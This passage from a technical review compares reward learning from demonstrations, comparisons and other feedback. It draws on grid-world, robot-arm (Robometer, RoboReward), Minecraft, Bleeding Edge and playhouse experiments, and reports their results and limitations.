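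Combining the two signals made the learned reward more accurate on two of the three grids. Baur and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. On the grid with a cliff, the distance was 0.614 with comparisons, 0.651 with demonstrations and 0.533 with both. Here too, the more accurate reward did not produce a better policy than demonstrations alone.

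Because combining all four kinds of feedback also increased the total amount, Baur and colleagues ran a second test with the same total for every combination. On Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone still scored 115.7, compared with 112.4 for all four kinds together. On the grid with a trap, comparisons alone scored 74.5, compared with only 46.3 for all four kinds. Splitting a small amount of feedback among several kinds can leave too little of the most useful one. A search program chose the split with the best true score. A person teaching a robot wouldn't have that score, so their split would probably do worse.

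Baur and colleagues also tested whether good feedback of one kind can make up for bad feedback of another. They made one kind very noisy and let the model go on assuming that it was reliable. With noisy comparisons, the learner with all four kinds kept at least 90% of its score on all three grids. Noisy demonstrations did far more damage:

| Task | All four kinds, reliable | All four kinds, noisy demonstrations | Reliable comparisons alone |
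|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 100.0 | 38.1 | 59.2 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 100.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 95.3 | 73.0 | 78.3 |

On every grid, the learner would have done better on average with its comparisons alone than with the noisy demonstrations and three reliable kinds of feedback combined. The standard errors for the noisy runs are large (9 to 17 points), so the difference on the grid with a trap could be due to chance.

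Baur and colleagues say their method removes the need to choose by hand how much each kind of feedback counts, but its formulas still include noise settings such as β. The noisy demonstrations did so much damage because the model used β = 10 when the true value was 0.1.

### What unlimited comparisons can establish

A theoretical result from 2026 seems to favor adding comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats a reward as a set of weights on known features and analyzes which weights remain possible after a teacher gives feedback. It assumes the teacher never makes a mistake, so each piece of feedback rules out every set of weights inconsistent with it.

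Suppose three routes start from the same point and have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. A demonstration of the best route shows that it is at least as good as the other two, but repeating it never rules out weights that rank the worst route above the middle one. Comparisons can show the same thing and can also rank the middle route above the worst. The proof extends this argument to all routes. Comparisons can supply every constraint that demonstrations supply, so unlimited comparisons leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations do, unless the demonstrations already imply every ordering.

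This proof supports using comparisons more than it supports combining them with demonstrations, since demonstrations add nothing once the comparisons are complete. The case for using both applies when there is little feedback. With five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because each one implies that the demonstrated choices are better than many alternatives. With about 15 to 20 pieces, comparisons did as well as demonstrations.

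How quickly comparisons help also depends on which ones the teacher chooses. In a grid world with lava, randomly chosen comparisons taught less than emergency stops, because two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava. The paper's algorithm chooses both the grid worlds and the feedback. When it combined demonstrations with a second kind of feedback, the resulting policies were close to optimal in 10 grid worlds not used for teaching. It did about as well with only one kind of feedback, so this test does not show a gain from combining them.

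The proof assumes that one reward fits all the feedback. Under that assumption, extra feedback can shrink the set of possible rewards but never removes the true one. If no reward fits, the set can shrink to a useless answer. It never becomes empty, because every constraint requires some weighted sum of features to be at least zero, and a reward with all its weights at zero always satisfies this. Contradictory feedback therefore cannot be detected by checking whether the set is empty.

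When a driver's demonstrations and comparisons imply opposite preferences about the gap to the car ahead, the only rewards that fit both ignore the gap. If they also conflict over speed, and speed is the only other feature, every way of driving gets the same reward, so the reward does not favor safe driving over a crash.

Feedback can conflict even when no two answers contradict each other. Let w₁ be the weight on the gap and w₂ the weight on speed, and consider the constraints w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ w₁ and −w₂ ≥ w₁. For each pair of constraints, some nonzero weights satisfy both, but only zero weights satisfy all three. A program that checked the feedback for contradictions one pair at a time would miss this conflict.

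The paper measures the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the set of possible rewards. That volume is zero in all of these cases, but it also approaches zero as consistent feedback narrows the set to the true reward. To tell these cases apart from successful learning, a program would have to check whether any nonzero reward still satisfies the constraints, and whether that reward still distinguishes the behaviors the person cared about.

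## Large robot and game models trained on both signals

A reward model fitted to one person's feedback on one task is little use for other tasks. Robotics researchers have therefore begun to train general reward models, which take a video of any robot and a written instruction and score how well the robot carries out the instruction. *Robometer* describes one that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons. It started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter network already trained on images and text. Its training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including failed attempts and some videos of people.

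### Progress labels and generated comparisons

Every frame of an expert demonstration gets a progress label equal to its position as a fraction of the video's length. In an eight-frame demonstration, the second frame gets 0.25 and the last gets 1. Because the label depends only on time, it keeps rising even if the robot pauses or fumbles. Operators tend to keep recording after the robot has finished, so the developers watched ten trajectories from each data source and chose a cutoff after which every frame counts as complete.

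No such formula works for a failed attempt, which may get halfway and then undo its own progress. Comparisons make these recordings usable, and the training program generates them in three ways:

- It pairs two attempts at the same instruction and prefers the expert demonstration to the failure, or the attempt with the higher recorded progress score.
- It pairs attempts at two different instructions, picks one of the instructions and prefers the attempt that followed it.
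- It plays part of a demonstration backward and prefers the version that runs forward.

These labels are automatic, as in the Atari study; nobody compared pairs of videos for Robometer. People supplied some of the underlying data, such as the progress scores in RoboArena, a collection of robot trials graded by human evaluators. Some of the data was unreliable. In one source, a vision-language model had invented the tasks and judged the outcomes, and the developers' filter removed 45% of that source's trajectories.

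A policy that trains on Robometer receives the progress score as its reward. The comparisons train a separate output, so they affect the reward only through the network weights that the two outputs share. Training does not require the preferred video to get the higher progress score, so the two outputs can disagree. In one small test, Robometer was used to pick the five best recordings of a robot unzipping a pencil case. Ranking by progress picked three successes and two partial successes, while ranking by comparisons replaced one of the successes with a failure.

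### What the comparisons added

To measure the effect of comparisons, the developers trained three versions of the model on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The first two used 1,709 successful demonstrations, and the third also used 1,929 failed attempts. They tested all three on LIBERO-90, a separate group of tasks. They then repeated the experiment with the full training data and tested on videos from real robots in new scenes.

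The table uses three measures. Progress agreement is the correlation between the model's score and time during a successful attempt. Ranking agreement (Kendall's tau) is the share of pairs the model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The gap is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

| Training signals | LIBERO-90: progress agreement | LIBERO-90: ranking agreement | LIBERO-90: gap | New scenes: progress agreement | New scenes: ranking agreement | New scenes: gap |
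|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels alone | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

On LIBERO-90, adding comparisons without failed attempts raised the share of pairs the model ordered correctly from about 82% to 87%, assuming no ties, but made its score rise less steadily during successful attempts. This could matter to a policy, which receives the score throughout an attempt. *Robometer* doesn't explain the loss of steadiness or report the variation between training runs, so part of the loss may be chance.

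Adding failed attempts reversed the loss and raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to about 96%. In simulation, policies also learned two LIBERO-90 tasks faster with this version than with either of the others. But the failed attempts more than doubled the number of trajectories, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. The test was also favorable, because the developers made both these failures and the LIBERO-90 failures by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to every action. In the new scenes, where the failures came from real robots, adding failures raised ranking agreement only from 0.54 to 0.64.

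Comparisons did not lower average scores in the new scenes, but the results differed between robots. On the SO-101, a small single arm, adding comparisons lowered progress agreement from 0.964 to 0.899, and adding failed attempts raised it only to 0.916. Ranking agreement on that robot rose from 0.533 to 0.867. On a two-armed Trossen robot, progress agreement rose from 0.199 to 0.902. The 0.199 score lowers the per-robot average for progress labels alone to 0.806, which does not match the 0.93 in the main results.

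The dedicated output for comparisons also helped. When the developers replaced it with the Bradley–Terry formula, ranking agreement in the new scenes was barely higher than with progress labels alone, and progress agreement was only 0.862.

The backward videos contributed the most of the three kinds of generated comparison. Training without them cut ranking agreement in the new scenes from 0.643 to 0.480 and progress agreement from 0.945 to 0.860. Much of the benefit therefore came from teaching the model to tell whether a task is moving forward or backward, which requires no judgment about how a robot should behave.

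### Top marks for the wrong object

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on progress labels without comparisons. The model scores finished attempts from 1 to 5. Every demonstration from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, counts as a 5. To create lower-scoring examples, they cut demonstrations short or paired them with instructions the robot had not followed.

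Without these artificial failures, the average error of the four-billion-parameter version rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points on a test covering many robots. The error hardly changed on RoboArena videos, probably because the training data already included real failures from that source.

*Robometer* reports that the trained model often gave a score of 5 when the robot handled the wrong object, although the correct score under the scoring guide is 1. The tests used a real Franka arm that started with a pretrained policy. Each reward model scored the arm's behavior and determined when the task was complete. Training lasted 10,000 steps, and each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

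| Task | Before training | Trained with RoboReward | Trained with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

In the bowl task, RoboReward signaled success 51 times, and 45 of those signals were false, often because the arm had moved some other object. Each false signal ended the attempt early and reinforced whatever the arm had just done. Robometer signaled success 18 times, all correctly.

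In the corn task, the arm tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a success, which allowed the arm to go on to the lid. The training setup reinforced the error because the penalty for each step was 2 points before the corn was scored as in the pot and 1 point afterward, so a false success halved the penalty for every later step. The trained policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

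This was a harsh test for RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues built to score finished attempts. Here it also scored unfinished ones, and a single 5 stopped the arm. If a model wrongly gave a 5 in 2% of independent checks, it would stop about 45% of attempts too early by the 30th check.

Lee and colleagues used a larger, eight-billion-parameter version to score only finished attempts by a different arm. Training raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, success reached 75% and 90%. Progress labels alone can therefore train a useful policy, although the errors still reduce success.

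The robot tests do not show how much of Robometer's advantage came from comparisons, because it also had more training data and a separate output for detecting success. In a more closely matched test, Robometer was trained on RoboReward's data. Its average ranking agreement in the new scenes was 0.552, against 0.502 for RoboReward at the same model size. But RoboReward ranked attempts better on four of the six robot datasets, including an xArm dataset where it scored 0.528 and Robometer scored 0.403. Robometer's average was higher because of large gains on the other two datasets.

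Robometer also makes errors about objects. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, training on its reward made the arm open the wrong drawer more often. Robometer had no recorded errors with the bowl, but that result comes from one scene and one training run.

The developers also note that Robometer works from a small sample of frames, so it can miss key events in a long task. They add that it has no direct information about contact forces or grip firmness and may misjudge rare kinds of failure. When they used it to detect failures in 100 recorded attempts at seven tasks, it caught an average of 77% of failures but also flagged 30% of successes as failures. In towel folding, it caught only 54% of failures.

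### Preferences that generated comparisons leave out

Robometer's comparisons rank the expert demonstration above a failure. That is reasonable if only task completion matters, but it leaves no way to record that a particular person wants something else. Suppose somebody wants a robot to carry a mug slowly and keep it away from a laptop. An attempt that does this but drops the mug at the last moment ranks below every successful demonstration, including one that swings the mug over the keyboard.

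The program's rule for attempts at the same instruction also cannot rank two successful demonstrations, because both have a final progress of 1. The model can therefore learn about style only from habits that distinguish demonstrations from failures. If experts in the training data usually move fast and failed attempts are often slow, the model could learn to associate speed with quality.

The reward in the bowl task favored speed for another reason. Each step earned the progress score minus 1, except that a successful final step had no deduction. If progress rises steadily and discounting is ignored, a success earns about −49 in total over 100 steps and about −29 over 60. A person who wants slow movement would have to overcome that difference.

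A user's own comparisons between successful attempts could supply the missing preference. The developers showed that Robometer adapts well to new data when they tuned it on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, and raised ranking agreement from 0.436 to 0.802. They did not tune it on a person's choices between two successful attempts.

### A game agent that rarely turned right

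A policy can fail to adopt a preference even when the comparisons express it clearly. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, found this in Bleeding Edge, a commercial 3D team game. Each player starts on a small island and leaves it by one of three jump pads. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the pad they chose, and they trained it in four steps:

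1. The agent imitated 9,875 hours of recorded human play. It then reached one of the pads in 56% of attempts.
2. It imitated 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, which raised that figure to 89%.
3. A synthetic annotator compared the agent's attempts. It preferred the chosen pad to the others, any pad to none and, within each of those groups, faster attempts to slower ones. A reward model learned from these comparisons.
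4. The agent trained on the learned reward for 9,600 attempts, or about a day of play.

The agent learned to reach the left pad consistently when the researchers chose that pad, but with the same procedure it reached the right pad only about 40% of the time when they chose that one. The reward model is unlikely to be the cause, because it ordered more than 90% of new pairs correctly after training on about 100 comparisons.

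Jelley and colleagues traced the problem to the second round of imitation. Players start the game at one of four places, two of them on the right. Of the attempts that reached the right pad after step 2, only 1% had started on the right. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that the agent already tries, and the agent almost never tried the preferred route from those two starting places.

By a rough count, there was little to learn from. If the agent reached the right pad in 30% of all attempts, about a third of its 89%, then only 0.3% of attempts started on the right and ended at the right pad, or 29 out of 9,600 without any improvement. An agent that always succeeded from the left-hand starting places and never from the right-hand ones would reach the pad 50% of the time, so 40% is not far below that limit.

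The selected demonstrations had made the agent more competent and less varied. To check this, the researchers skipped step 2 and trained the step 1 agent directly on comparisons. This agent learned the left and right pads more evenly but had a lower final success rate. This resembles a problem that Razin and colleagues analyzed in language models, where an accurate reward gives little guidance if the policy's likely outputs all score about the same.

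An extra round of imitation fixed the problem. Before step 4, the researchers used the reward model to score the attempts it had been trained on and trained the agent to imitate the top 20%. The preferred route then appeared often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it, and the agent learned to reach the right pad consistently within the same day of training. This fix uses comparisons to select new demonstrations from the agent's own play, so it requires at least a few attempts that reach the right pad.

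### Small losses in Minecraft and gains in a playhouse

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 MineRL BASALT contest. Teams trained agents for four Minecraft tasks that have no built-in score, such as building a house that fits into a village. The organizers provided more than 600 hours of demonstrations and a baseline agent that only imitated them. Human judges compared videos of the agents, and a rating system turned their choices into scores.

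Two teams designed methods that used both signals. KAIROS trained its agent simultaneously to imitate demonstrations and to maximize a reward learned from comparisons. KABasalt planned to train its agent first by imitation and then on a reward learned from comparisons.

| Agent | Find a cave | Make a waterfall | Build an animal pen | Build a house | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
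| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |

Both teams averaged slightly below the baseline, and their clearest loss was in building animal pens. The differences in average score are tiny compared with a random agent's score of −1.35, and both teams beat the baseline at building houses. Milani and colleagues do not report results for either entry without comparisons, so something else in the teams' methods could be the cause. The contest also allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one graphics processor for all four tasks. The winning team, GoUp, averaged 0.73 by combining imitation with object detectors and hand-written rules.

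A DeepMind team used far more feedback and found a clear gain. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained agents to follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated playhouse. The agents first imitated people. Annotators then watched recorded episodes and placed about 5.1 million marks at moments of progress or error. The reward model treated each mark as a comparison between the moments before and after it, so annotators didn't have to compare two unrelated episodes.

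The agents kept an imitation loss while training on this reward. In live tests, they satisfied their human partners in 89% of interactions, which was 93% of the rate for people in the same role and significantly better than imitation alone. On a tower-building task, each of two rounds of new feedback improved the agent, and after the second it did better than people.

The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving around and handling objects. The part of the policy that decided when to speak also needed a penalty for drifting from its imitation-trained starting point. Abramson and colleagues do not report how the agents behaved without that penalty. They also warn that an agent may hesitate to take a step that annotators usually mark as an error, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal. The passive agents in Montezuma's Revenge had shown a similar reluctance,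 but the playhouse experiment did not measure it.
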